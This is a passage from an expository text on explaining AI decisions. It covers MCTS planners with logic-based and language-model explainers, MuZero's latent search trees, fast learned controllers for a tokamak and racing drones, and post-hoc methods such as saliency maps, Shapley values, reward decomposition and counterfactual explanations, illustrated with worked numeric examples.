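Templates also limit what people can ask. The system in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets dispatchers type questions in their own words. A language model assigns each question about a decision to one of 26 types and writes the matching logical statement. Ordinary code evaluates the statement on the tree, and a language model turns the result into prose. The model can still misread the question or misreport the result, but it does not calculate the evidence.

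The team wrote 620 questions with reference answers and ran each one three times. They scored the output with FactCC, an automatic test of factual consistency, and BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, neither of which uses the search tree. In the stricter of two counts, apparently based on one answer per question, Llama 3.1 passed the FactCC test 26% of the time alone and 68% with the logic. GPT-4o passed 42% of the time alone and 72% with the logic. The logic helped a great deal, but more than a quarter of each model's answers still failed with it.

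The fuller version, *LogiEx* (2026), adds "what if" questions that start new searches, and reports that practitioners preferred its explanations to the alternatives. It also claims up to 7.9 times the semantic similarity of a language model alone. The 2025 results show the same ratio, 97.5% against a baseline of 12.3%, so the ratio is high largely because the baseline scored so low.

### Proven wins and losses as reasons

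Kowalski and colleagues start from the search itself. Some of the many optional enhancements that improve MCTS's play also store information that is easier to put into words than an average. One keeps the worst and best results still possible at each node. When the two bounds meet, the program has proved the outcome.

In a game of Connect Four, the bounds proved that one of the rejected moves loses, although its average score of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1 looks slightly favourable. They also proved that the move the program played, which had an average of 0.59, wins within two turns. The explanation "This move forces a win in two turns" is short and true, and anyone who knows the rules can check it.

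Another enhancement records how well a move does as a reply to the move before it. In a position from the board game Breakthrough, the chosen move had a worse overall record than an alternative (0.28 against 0.50) but a better record as a reply to the opponent's last move (0.72 against 0.48). A player can learn from this that the move was good because of what the opponent had just done, which the tree's usual statistics would not show.

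A cooling plant has no equivalent of a forced win. The planner could still prove that setting 8 is better than setting 5 if the worst possible result of 8 beat the best possible result of 5, but bounds that tight will be rare because the weather is uncertain and the value estimates are learned. Some enhancements also change how the program chooses, so adding them to improve explanations can change its decisions. Kowalski and colleagues note that consistent descriptions become harder to produce as the number of enhancements grows.

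Their prototype also shows that a template can easily overstate weak evidence. In the Gomoku position described earlier, it labels 89 of the available moves a "highly likely win" but the position as balanced. If even one of those move labels were right, the program could play that move and the position would not be balanced. Kowalski and colleagues offer these texts as examples and did not test them on users.

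### A language model without the logic

A tool that relies on formal logic needs new templates and variables whenever the planning problem changes. In May 2026, Lu and colleagues proposed leaving the logic out and having a language model work directly from the recorded tree. Their system has five steps:

1. The planner saves the tree for each decision, including visit counts, value estimates, available actions and outcomes.
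2. The language model Llama 3.3 extracts the user's intent, which consists of the type of question, the state, the action and, where relevant, the path.
3. An answerability check decides whether the saved tree has enough evidence. For now, this step uses hand-written rules and a person.
4. If the evidence is too thin, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant node. Lu and colleagues call this targeted expansion.
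5. The language model writes an answer from the question, the extracted intent and the tree's statistics.

The researchers tested the system on FrozenLake, a small grid in which an agent crosses slippery ice to a goal while avoiding holes, and often slides in a direction it did not choose. They wrote 21 questions and annotated each with the correct intent. The model identified the type of question correctly in 18 cases, the state in 20, the path in 19 and the action in only 15, or 71.4%. Mistakes about the action matter most, because the later steps will then collect evidence about something the user did not ask. The answerability check was right all 21 times, which is less surprising because it uses hand-written rules and involves a person.

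Lu and colleagues checked whether each answer mentioned the key evidence, such as the agent's action and the risks. Fifteen of the 21 answers passed every check. The paper gives two different counts of the answers that mention the agent's decision, 16 in its table and 15 in its text. The team ran no user study and calls the results preliminary.

A keyword check cannot verify the numbers in an answer. This matters for the one full answer in the paper, where the user asks why the agent chose Left. The answer first explains why the agent rejected Down and Right, then lists the data for all three actions.

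| Action | Risk in the explanation | Risk in the data list | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (chosen) | not given | 58.4% | −0.733 |
| Down | 34.1% | 78.4% | −0.789 |
| Right | 60.0% | 60.0% | −0.761 |

The answer gives the risk of Down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next. If the first figure were right, Down would be the safest of the three actions, and the agent could not have rejected it for its high risk. The second figure fits the explanation better, but a reader without the tree cannot tell which is correct. Lu and colleagues criticise the answer for its length and for leaving out other available actions, but do not mention the contradiction.

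Even if the answer's figure is right, its reason may be wrong. The usual rule of playing the most-visited action has no separate term for risk. Risk affects the choice indirectly, because falling into a hole lowers an action's value. But the answer gives "risk avoidance" as a separate reason. It also gives a visit count only for Left, so the user cannot check whether Left was the most-visited action.

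### Simulations run after the decision

Better language models will not fix one problem with targeted expansion. Suppose the manager asks why the planner did not choose setting 2, which averaged a value of 0.40 over 5 of the 100 simulations. The true answer is that setting 2 had a low prior and did poorly in those few simulations.

An explainer may judge five simulations too few and run 500 more. If the average for setting 2 then falls to 0.35, the explainer can truthfully write that setting 2 performed worse than setting 8 in hundreds of simulations, but the planner did not have those simulations when it chose. If the average instead rises to 0.58, setting 2 may have been the better choice, but the planner still rejected it because of the low prior and the five poor results. The new simulations help establish whether setting 2 was any good, but they do not show why the planner rejected it.

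Lu and colleagues say that expanding the tree prevents explanations based on incomplete evidence. But the decision was based on incomplete evidence, and a faithful explanation has to include that fact.

The 2024 paratransit tool can also run extra simulations, but its wording makes them hard to tell apart from the original search. According to a printed answer about an alternative vehicle, the planner "dove deeper into its decision-making process" and examined 74 new scenarios. The alternative still was not the best choice, partly because the passenger would arrive about 33 minutes early in 84% of the new scenarios. A dispatcher could easily take this as the reason for the original decision. Survey participants rated such answers slightly above the others for showing how accurate the planner was, with an average of 4.08 out of 5 against 3.98 and 3.96. These differences are small compared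 with the spread of the ratings, but participants clearly did not mark the answers down for describing later work.

The extra simulations may also make the comparison unfair. MCTS tends to find better follow-up actions as it spends more time on a branch, so the average for setting 2 may rise only because it has now had 505 simulations while setting 8 has had 60. A fair test would expand both branches, using the network weights and forecasts the planner had when it chose.

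A tool could avoid the confusion by first giving the visits and values at the time of the decision and then reporting any later simulations separately. One of the sample questions in the 2024 paper reflects this distinction by asking whether the planner would change its recommendation if it searched the other option further. The "what if" questions in *LogiEx* are less likely to cause confusion when they change the conditions. If the manager asks what would happen with twice the evening crowd, she knows she is asking for a new search.

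### When the nodes are not states

The logic checks and rule queries work because their programs can read a temperature, a base's health or an arrival time from each node. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, builds trees whose nodes have no such labels. It plans without a simulator or the rules of the game, using three learned functions that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes. A representation function turns recent observations into a vector (a list of numbers), which becomes the root of the tree. A dynamics function takes a vector and an action and predicts a reward and the next vector. A prediction function turns each vector into priors and a value estimate. The search then runs much as in AlphaZero.

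In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) explain that MuZero learns these functions by comparing its predicted priors, values and rewards with the results of games it has played. The standard objective does not require a vector to contain a recoverable picture of the board or the screen. In such a cooling planner, no particular number would have to represent the water temperature, so a program checking AG(temperature ≤ 24) would have no temperature value to read. The 2022 Tug of War study excluded MuZero from its method for this reason, and Lam and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet reliably translate such vectors into terms a person can use.

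One approach is to compare predicted vectors with vectors computed from real observations. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) did this for MountainCar, a simple task in which a car must climb out of a valley, using vectors of only four numbers. It plotted the vectors encoded at each step of a real run next to those predicted from the run's first state alone. Guei and colleagues report that the two often diverged.

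Guei and colleagues trained a decoder, a network that turns each vector back into an image, alongside MuZero on Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. This did not greatly change how well MuZero played. The decoded boards were accurate for the first few predicted steps and blurry after 20. The Atari images were worse, particularly for small moving objects. In one Gomoku tree, some nodes matched no legal position. At one node a player had placed a stone on an occupied point, and at another White completed five in a row after Black had already won.

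MuZero could still choose good moves from such trees. In Go, the errors in its value estimates partly cancelled when the search averaged them. In Gomoku, the estimates stayed close to the true result for about ten steps past the end of the game. More simulations kept improving its play in both games, but in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man its scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. A good decision can therefore rest on an average over many futures that could never happen, so it is misleading to give one of them as the reason.

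A decoded image also reflects the decoder's own mistakes. In Breakout, the decoder failed to draw the ball even from a vector computed directly from the current screen. MuZero still averaged about 359 points, which it could hardly have done without some information about the ball. An investigator who sees no ball in a decoded node therefore cannot conclude that MuZero had lost that information.

*Combining AI Control Systems and Human Decision Support via Robustness and Criticality* (2024) explains MuZero decisions without examining the search tree, by looking for changes in the situation that would have led to a different decision. This can show an operator which circumstances the decision depended on, but not which simulated futures counted against the alternatives. Because the method does not need a tree, it can in principle also work for a controller that does no search.

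## Why fast feedback controllers leave no reasons to report

The valve controller beneath the planner uses a fixed calculation to turn the latest readings into a valve position, and repeats it every 10 milliseconds. It does not search through alternative positions, so if the building manager asks why the valve opened to 60%, there is no search tree or list of rejected positions to retrieve.

### One control period

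Suppose the controller has only two inputs, the water's temperature above its target in degrees, e, and the latest change in pump pressure in bar, r. Its network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂. In each period it computes

h₁ = max(0, 2e + 5r)

h₂ = max(0, −3e + 5r)

opening = 48 + 4h₁ − 2h₂.

If the water is 1 degree too warm and the pressure has risen by 0.2 bar, h₁ is 3, h₂ is 0 and the valve opens to 60%. If the water is exactly on target, both units are 1 and the valve opens to 50%. The controller sends its number to the valve, the sensors take new readings, and the calculation starts again.

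The planner's record at least contains visits and values for setting 5, which the planner did not choose. In the controller, 50% never appears as an option, so the only available answer to "why 60% and not 50%?" is that other readings would have produced 50%.

The options were weighed during training. Kaufmann and colleagues trained the drone Swift on 100 million simulated steps, using a second network, the critic, to estimate value. For the tokamak controller in Lausanne, Degrave and colleagues typically ran 5,000 simulators in parallel for one to three days. The policy network produced an average voltage and a spread for each coil, and training tried random voltages within that spread to find better ones. Before running the network on the real machine, the team removed the part that computed the spread, so the final version produces one voltage per coil. Its weights store the combined effect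 of all those trials, but no weight corresponds to a particular comparison.

An investigator who still has the critic could use it to score an alternative action. This would be a new calculation, like the simulations that a tree explainer runs after the decision. The critic may also have information that the controller lacked. Swift's critic received the simulated drone's exact position, orientation and velocity, while the policy received only estimates.

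### A tokamak and two racing drones

| | Tokamak controller (2022) | Swift (2023) | MonoRace (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per second | 10,000 | at most 125, at 8 ms per network pass | 500 |
| Inputs | 91 magnetic and current readings, plus targets | 31 numbers | 24 numbers |
| Outputs | 19 coil voltages | total thrust and three rotation rates | four motor commands |

The tokamak controller replaced several hand-designed loops and a real-time calculation of the plasma's shape. Degrave and colleagues thought it reasonable to aim for a plasma current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and a boundary within 2 centimetres. In their first test, the typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. The same method produced a controller that held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

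Other groups have since applied learning to more parts of plasma control. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addressed an instability that can disrupt the plasma. The DIII-D controller of Subbotin and colleagues followed in 2025. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) examined how to shut down a plasma safely in the Lausanne machine.

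Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions. It lost four by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that sends commands directly to its motors and uses only one camera and its inertial sensors. In Abu Dhabi in April 2025, it beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, and its fastest two-lap run took 16.56 seconds. The official results give no finishing time for the human pilot in any of those three heats, or for either side in the final. The fastest human time elsewhere in the knockout was 19.14 seconds.

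A human pilot won at the next championship, in January 2026, when MinChan Kim beat a drone from another team, TII Racing, by five races to four. According to Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), the drone hit a gate in the deciding race and could not recover.

### One action among thousands

MonoRace issued about 8,280 sets of motor commands in its fastest run, and few of them can have mattered much on their own. The effect of a single command is easier to calculate for the valve. Suppose each extra percentage point of opening cools the water by 0.002 degrees per second. If one command is 50% instead of 60%, the water is 0.0002 degrees warmer when the next command arrives. An ordinary thermometer would not detect that difference, and later commands correct it. If the same error lasted a minute uncorrected, the water would be 1.2 degrees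 warmer.

Single actions matter more when the system being controlled is unstable. Degrave and colleagues controlled one tall plasma whose vertical drift grew at a rate of more than 1.4 kilohertz. At 1,400 per second, an uncorrected drift grows by about 15% in one control period and fourfold in ten, so there is still time for the next few commands to correct a poor one.

An early MonoRace policy overheated the drone's motors by switching them almost exclusively between minimum and maximum. The motors respond over about 25 milliseconds, or more than 12 control periods, so the drone's motion depended mostly on the fraction of time each motor was commanded to run at maximum. Explaining why one command was at maximum would not have revealed this. The team solved the overheating problem by penalising large changes between commands during training.

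An action is also hard to separate from the ones before it, because each observation is partly the result of earlier actions. The valve opened because the water was warm, but the water may have been warm because the valve was too far closed a minute earlier. Four of Swift's 31 inputs describe its previous action, and its reward favoured small changes from one action to the next. Part of the reason for its thrust at any moment is therefore that the thrust was similar a moment before.

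Some controllers also respond to a history that the current reading does not show. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state h, from one period to the next:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), aₜ = g(hₜ).

A controller with memory can respond differently to two identical readings. The tokamak policy has no memory, although its critic had one during training. Degrave and colleagues suggest that a recurrent policy might remove some small, persistent errors, but they warn that it could adapt too closely to the simulator.

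Even a network without memory may depend on components that have it. Both drones estimate their position with a Kalman filter, a program that combines each new measurement with its previous estimate, so each estimate depends on the flight so far. Swift's commands then pass through a conventional controller that adds up past errors. An investigator therefore cannot reconstruct either drone's motor commands from the current sensor readings alone.

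### Explaining the trajectory

It usually makes more sense to explain a trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, … over a period of time, than a single action. The manager will learn more by asking why the water became too cold between 14:00 and 14:05 than by asking about one valve position.

In the split-S, one of Swift's manoeuvres, a drone flies through an upper gate and then dives back through a lower one. The human pilots were faster at the beginning and end of the manoeuvre, but Swift was faster overall because it made a tighter turn. Its slower entrance makes sense as part of the whole turn, but someone who compared speeds only at the entrance would conclude that Swift was flying badly there.

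Degrave and colleagues found a similar pattern in the tokamak controller. When they required it only to maintain the plasma's position and current, it produced a less elongated plasma, a shape they had not specified, and this removed the vertical instability. The advantage of this shape explains a long series of commands, but not why one coil received a particular voltage in a particular period.

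Someone still has to choose where the trajectory begins. If it begins at 14:00, the cold water may look like the result of a valve that closed too slowly, but if it begins at 13:55, the planner's change of setting may look like the cause. Both accounts can be accurate, and which one is useful depends on what the manager wants to change.

### No time to ask

The valve controller's period is 10 milliseconds. Suppose one evaluation of its network takes 0.1 milliseconds. Many post-hoc methods, including those that estimate Shapley values, run the network repeatedly on altered inputs. A method that needs 2,000 evaluations takes

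2,000 × 0.1 ms = 200 ms = 0.2 s,

which is 20 control periods. If the method runs continuously, it can explain five commands a second and will miss the other 95.

The tokamak leaves even less time. Its network has to finish within 50 microseconds because logging and other work take up the rest of each control cycle. If every evaluation took that long, 2,000 would take 0.1 seconds, or 1,000 cycles. On Swift's computer, at 8 milliseconds each, 2,000 evaluations would take 16 seconds, nearly as long as MonoRace's fastest run.

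These calculations assume a computer does one evaluation at a time. Some methods use independent evaluations, which a large enough processor could run in parallel. Simpler methods also need far fewer evaluations. But faster computation does not help a person read the result in time.

Kaufmann and colleagues report that Swift took off, on average, 120 milliseconds before the human pilots at the start of a race. An expert pilot needs 220 milliseconds to react. In that time, the valve controller completes 22 cycles, MonoRace's controller 110 and the tokamak's 2,200. The experiment with two plasmas lasted less than 220 milliseconds.

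Those pilots were also watching, with their hands on the controls. A person who takes over from an automated system first has to notice a problem and work out what is happening. Drivers who take over from automated cars typically need a few seconds. Even two seconds is long enough for 200 valve commands or 20,000 sets of coil voltages.

The time available for a useful intervention depends on the plant as well as the controller. The manager cannot veto a valve command, but the water takes most of a minute to warm by a degree, so she could read an explanation of the last ten seconds and switch to manual control before the building became uncomfortable. A drone pilot would not have time to do this, because a drone at MonoRace's top speed of 28 metres per second covers six metres in 220 milliseconds.

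### A linear controller is just as fast

Engineers have used fast control loops for decades, and they understand many of them well. The standard example is the linear controller

u = −Kx.

Here x lists how far the plant is from its target, u lists the adjustments to make, and K is a table of fixed numbers called gains. The hand-written valve rule described earlier has this form, with x as the water's temperature above its target and u as the opening above its usual position. With K = −8, the valve opens by 8 percentage points for each degree. (K is negative because opening the valve lowers the temperature.)

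This controller is at least as fast as the network and also compares no alternatives. Each command has just as little effect, and each reading still depends on earlier commands. Designers often calculate K by minimising a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort, so options may also have been weighed beforehand. But the manager does not need a reason for each command, because one number, K, describes the controller's response to every temperature.

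The rule also allows a proof about every trajectory at once. Write the plant as

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ.

Substituting the rule for u gives

xₜ₊₁ = (A − BK)xₜ.

In the simplest model of the valve, A = 1, because the temperature stays where it is if the valve does not move from its usual position. B = −0.00002, the effect of one extra percentage point over one period. Then A − BK = 0.99984, so the error shrinks slightly in every period and halves about every 43 seconds, whatever the starting temperature. When x has several components, A − BK is a matrix, and the error dies away if all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size. (Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks certain directions.)

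The proof holds for the model, but real pipes cause delays and real valves have limits. Degrave and colleagues point out that conventional tokamak controllers are based on linear approximations and take substantial engineering work to redesign when the target plasma changes. A large table of gains is also hard to read. A linear rule from the tokamak's 91 readings to its 19 voltages would have 1,729 gains, though engineers could still run the stability calculation on it.

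The two-unit network above is also linear, but only in pieces. If the pressure change stays at 0.2 bar, the valve moves by 6 percentage points per degree when the water is more than half a degree too cold, by 14 near the target, and by 8 when the water is more than a third of a degree too warm. A person can remember these three gains. Swift's policy has 256 hidden units, each with two possible slopes, so there are up to 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) combinations. Many of these cannot occur, but a list of the rest would still be useless to a reader.

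An engineer can calculate the gains at one operating point and may be able to prove that the system is stable near it. Farther from that point, the gains are different and the proof may not hold. Degrave and colleagues tested their controllers extensively but left a mathematical analysis of the controllers' robustness to future work.

van Zijl (2022), in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Increase Transparency of Reinforcement Learning*, looked for approximate gains in a simulated aircraft controller that keeps adapting in flight. The thesis estimates them over segments of 100 samples and follows how they change after an aileron, one of the surfaces that roll the aircraft, loses a quarter of its effectiveness. The gains describe a stretch of flight, so they can reveal a change in behaviour that no single command would show.

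### Explaining a crash afterwards

Investigators can examine a fast controller's failures afterwards. Several of MonoRace's crashes happened too quickly for anyone to intervene, but the team later traced them to a faulty measurement.

The drone's motors could produce up to 7 g of thrust. Together with vibration and sensor noise, this pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, and it began to return wrong values. The Kalman filter used these values to update its estimate of the drone's position, so the network was soon steering from a wrong estimate that its own hard manoeuvres had helped to cause.

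Bahnam and colleagues established this by comparing the drone's recorded accelerations with those that a physical model predicted. The two differed sharply during one split-S. When the team recalculated the flight path with the model's values, it led into the gate that the drone had hit. The team also used each path to draw the gates' outlines on the recorded camera images, and the outlines from the recalculated path matched the real gates much better.

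The team then changed the software to use the model's accelerations whenever they differed too much from the sensor's. With one of the racing networks, the drone crashed in two of four flights before the change and completed all three after it. Seven flights are too few to estimate a crash rate, but the recalculated paths are separate evidence that the team had found the cause.

This explains the drone's trajectory but not any single motor command. Nobody had to interpret the network's weights, because the fault was in the network's input. If the position had been accurate and the drone had still hit the gate, the team could have used the same logs to rule out the accelerometer, but they would have had to explain what the network did with a correct position.

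## Post-hoc methods for feedback controllers

When a controller's inputs were correct but its action looks wrong, an investigator has to work out what the network did with those inputs. One way is to rerun the network on inputs she chooses and see how the output changes. Saliency maps, Shapley values and most counterfactual explanations rely on such reruns. Reward decomposition, by contrast, normally works only if the designers trained the controller for it.

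### Saliency maps

A saliency method takes one observation s, alters one part of it at a time and measures how much the controller's output f changes. The saliency of part i is

|f(s) − f(s with part i altered)|.

This gives one score for each part. If the observation is an image, the scores form a heat map, and the bright areas are the parts that changed the output most when altered.

The scores depend on how the investigator alters the inputs. In the two-input valve network, the valve opens to 60% when the water is 1 degree too warm and the pressure has just risen by 0.2 bar. Setting the temperature error to zero changes the opening to 50%, and setting the pressure change to zero changes it to 56%. Temperature scores 10 and pressure 4, so temperature seems to matter more. But if the investigator instead raises the inputs by 0.1 degree and 0.1 bar, temperature moves the opening by 0.8 percentage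 points and pressure moves it by 2, so pressure ranks first. Both calculations are correct. The first removes each reading's departure from normal, while the second makes a small change, and its ranking depends on treating a tenth of a degree as comparable to a tenth of a bar.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed the conclusions researchers had drawn from saliency maps of agents (the field's term for learned controllers), most of which play video games. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas of the map to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour, but only 3 came with any further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver in the game but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

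Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims. They reasoned that if an object is bright in a saliency map because the agent has learned a concept such as "tunnel", the brightness should follow the object when it moves. Most saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which produces pictures the game would never show. Atrey and colleagues instead used versions of two Atari games that let them change the game's state and have the game draw the new picture.

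In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Trained agents are known to open a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map was bright around the tunnel, as if the agent had learned to aim at it. To test this, the researchers shifted the whole wall sideways. The area around the tunnel became dimmer when the wall moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was.

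In saliency maps of an agent playing the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. The agent may have used the score to track its progress along its route. Researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward in every case, by differing amounts, but the maps barely changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The agent therefore used the score in some way that the maps could not show.

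The third claim was that the agent watches nearby enemies in Amidar. Across 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the link between an enemy's brightness and its distance was weak, and its direction varied among the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, the link almost disappeared.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool for forming hypotheses, which must then be tested separately. When the brightness does not follow the tunnel, their experiments do not settle whether the agent lacks a general concept of a tunnel or the map misses what the agent uses. In either case, nobody can infer the concept from the brightness. A separate test is easy for a valve. If a map suggests that pressure matters, an engineer can vary the pressure in a simulator and record the valve openings, which are better evidence than the map.

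### Shapley values

Altering one input at a time can miss inputs whose effects depend on each other. If either of two thermometers is enough to keep the valve open, altering each one alone changes nothing, and both get a score of zero. Shapley values avoid this by measuring an input's effect in every possible combination with the others. They come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it.

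Let F be the set of n inputs, and let v(C) be the controller's output when it knows only the inputs in a subset C. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every subset C that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when input i joins the subset. The first is a weight. If the inputs arrived in random order, it would be the probability that exactly those in C came before i.

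For the valve, suppose an unknown input takes its normal value of zero. The opening is then 48% with neither input known, 56% with only temperature known, 50% with only pressure known and 60% with both. Temperature adds 8 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 9. Pressure adds 2 or 4, so its value is 3. Shapley values always add up to the total change, which here is the 12 points between 48% and 60%.

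Each additional input doubles the number of subsets, so a controller with 20 inputs has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. At 0.1 milliseconds per subset, calculating the Shapley values exactly takes about 105 seconds. For the drone Swift, which has 31 inputs and a slower network, it would take 199 days. Programs therefore usually sample some of the orderings and report an estimate. For a linear controller, neither going through every subset nor sampling is necessary, because each input's Shapley value is its gain multiplied by its distance from normal.

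A real controller always receives a full set of readings, so a method that treats some inputs as "unknown" must choose how to fill them in, and more computing power does not settle that choice. One option is to draw the missing values from past data without regard to the known inputs, which can create impossible combinations, such as a pump that is off while water flows at full speed. The other is to draw only values that fit the known inputs, but then an input can get credit even though the controller never uses it. For example, if two thermometers sit on the same pipe and the controller uses only the first, the second still gets a score because it helps predict the first. Researchers disagree about which option is better, and an explanation that does not specify its choice is ambiguous.

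An investigator also has to choose which output to explain. Some researchers had applied Shapley values to an agent's value estimate. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that the results have no meaningful relation to the agent's behaviour or performance. Its example is a grid with two rows of two squares below a goal. Each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 10, so the return is 9 from the upper row and 8 from the lower, although the best move is north from every square.

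When the agent's position is unknown, the value estimate is the average, 8.5. If the agent is known to be in the lower row, the estimate falls to 8. This drop of 0.5 is the same whether or not the column is already known, so the row has a Shapley value of −0.5. But an agent that did not know its row would still go north and earn 8, so the row contributes nothing to the agent's behaviour or performance.

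Shapley values computed on an agent's value estimate can miss the features that determine its action. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value estimate is 0 in every position it reaches. Every square then has a Shapley value of 0, including the two squares with the opposing marks that force the agent to block. The opposite error could occur in a cooling plant. If a hot afternoon lowered the expected return of every valve position by the same amount, the outdoor temperature would get a large score, although it would not affect which position was best.

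Beechey and colleagues propose measuring performance directly. They hide some inputs from the agent in one state, let it act on the rest and record the return it earns. The row in the grid then correctly gets a score of 0. Scores for performance can also differ from scores for the action. In one square of another grid, the horizontal position did more than the vertical one to make the best move likely. But the two contributed equally to performance, because the horizontal position also made the worst move more likely.

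The same team's *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes explanations of an agent's behaviour, of the outcomes of that behaviour, and of predictions of those outcomes. Suppose a driverless car reaches a junction where a sign shows an arrow towards its destination and the distance to it. The car follows the arrow and turns right, but the route to the left is just as long. The arrow explains why the car turned right but has no effect on the outcome, the length of the trip. The distance on the sign helps an observer predict that outcome, even if the car ignores the distance.

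A variation on this example shows why a log may not be enough to calculate Shapley values. Car A follows the arrow and ignores the distance. Car B turns right if it detects either the arrow or the figure of 10 miles. Each car chooses at random if everything it uses is hidden. With the whole sign visible, the two cars behave identically. But the Shapley values for turning right are 0.5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance in car A, and 0.25 for each in car B. The difference comes entirely from what each car would do with part of the sign hidden, which may never have happened. An investigator has to test this behaviour or make an assumption about it, and that assumption will affect the scores.

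### Reward decomposition

None of these scores tells the building manager what was wrong with the alternative. If the controller chooses actions by their value estimates, reward decomposition can. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, describe the method. The designers divide the reward into types, such as comfort and energy, and the agent learns a separate value estimate Q_c for each type c. The total is

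Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

and the agent takes the action with the largest total. To explain a choice, the method compares two actions type by type.

Suppose the valve controller worked this way and had to choose between opening the valve further and holding it still.

| Part of the value | Open | Hold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | +8 | +3 | +5 |
| Energy | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| Wear on the valve | −1 | 0 | −1 |
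| Total | +2 | +1 | +1 |

The controller opens the valve because, by its estimates, the gain in temperature control outweighs the extra energy use and wear. The manager can also see how close the decision was. If the weight on energy were more than a third higher and the estimates stayed the same, the controller would leave the valve where it is.

An ordinary controller cannot produce this table. It learns from the total reward, so it would store only the totals of 2 and 1, which many different splits add up to. To produce the table, Anderson and colleagues had to build an agent with six reward types and a separate neural network for each, and train it for 30,000 games. For a policy that does not compare values when it runs, such as Swift's, engineers could train a critic divided by reward type afterwards, but the policy would not have used it to choose its actions.

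*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) argues that the separate values for each type of reward reflect the agent's real decision-making because the agent learned them in training, whereas a saliency map may be unfaithful. This is right for an agent that chooses by adding these values, but the values can still be bad predictions. In most situations, Anderson and colleagues' agent did not attack its own side, yet it expected heavy penalties for doing so even when it was attacking enemies. It had sometimes acted at random during training, so its estimates included penalties for future random attacks on friends. These pessimistic estimates remained after training, when the agent no longer acted at random. Showing the six values as separate bars revealed this fault, which their total would have hidden.

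Another limit of the method is that it shows opening the valve scores 8 for temperature but not which readings led to that score. Some rewards are also hard to divide usefully, such as the energy-only reward of Luo and colleagues' chiller controller.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar situation in which the controller would have acted differently. Starting from the real state s, the method searches for the closest state s′ in which the controller takes another action, or an action that the user names.

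If the manager asks what would have made the two-input network open the valve to 50% instead of 60%, there is more than one answer. The valve would have opened to 50% if the water had been 1 degree cooler, or if the pressure had fallen by 0.3 bar instead of rising by 0.2. Which change is "smallest" depends on how the method compares one degree with half a bar, and the pump may not be able to produce a 0.3 bar fall in pressure.

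Another kind of counterfactual keeps the state and changes the action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) takes this approach. The method needs a simulator that can run the alternative forward, and someone has to decide how long the alternative should last. Since a single valve command barely affects the water, the manager would learn more from simulating a full minute at the lower opening.

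Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in research on explaining reinforcement learning, and most tests have used simple grids and games. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tests four counterfactual methods on a more practical problem, a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme. The agent observes 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each of five stations. It then chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to and how many to move, up to 10. Its reward function penalises shortages heavily and transfers slightly.

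One study tested four methods of finding a state in which an agent would act differently. It used the 100 states, out of 306 the agent had encountered, where the best and worst actions differed most. GANterfactual-RL trains one network to alter states and another to check whether the results look real. The other three methods, all versions of RACCER, search the simulator for states the agent could reach. The basic version uses a tree search and Advance uses an evolutionary algorithm, both starting from the present state. Rewind goes back a few steps and searches for a different course of events from there.

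| Method | Preparation | Time per explanation | Features changed, of 38 | Plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 14 to 16 hours | under 1 ms | about 26 | 82% |
| RACCER (basic) | none | 191 s | about 12 | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 s | about 22 | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 s | about 23 | 100% |

(The range for preparation reflects two figures in the paper.) All four methods found an answer for 99% of the states. In 18% of cases, the fast method produced an impossible state, such as a station with more bikes than it has room for. The slower methods avoided this, but even the fastest of them took 35 seconds. A bike operator could wait that long, but it is about 3,500 control periods of the valve.

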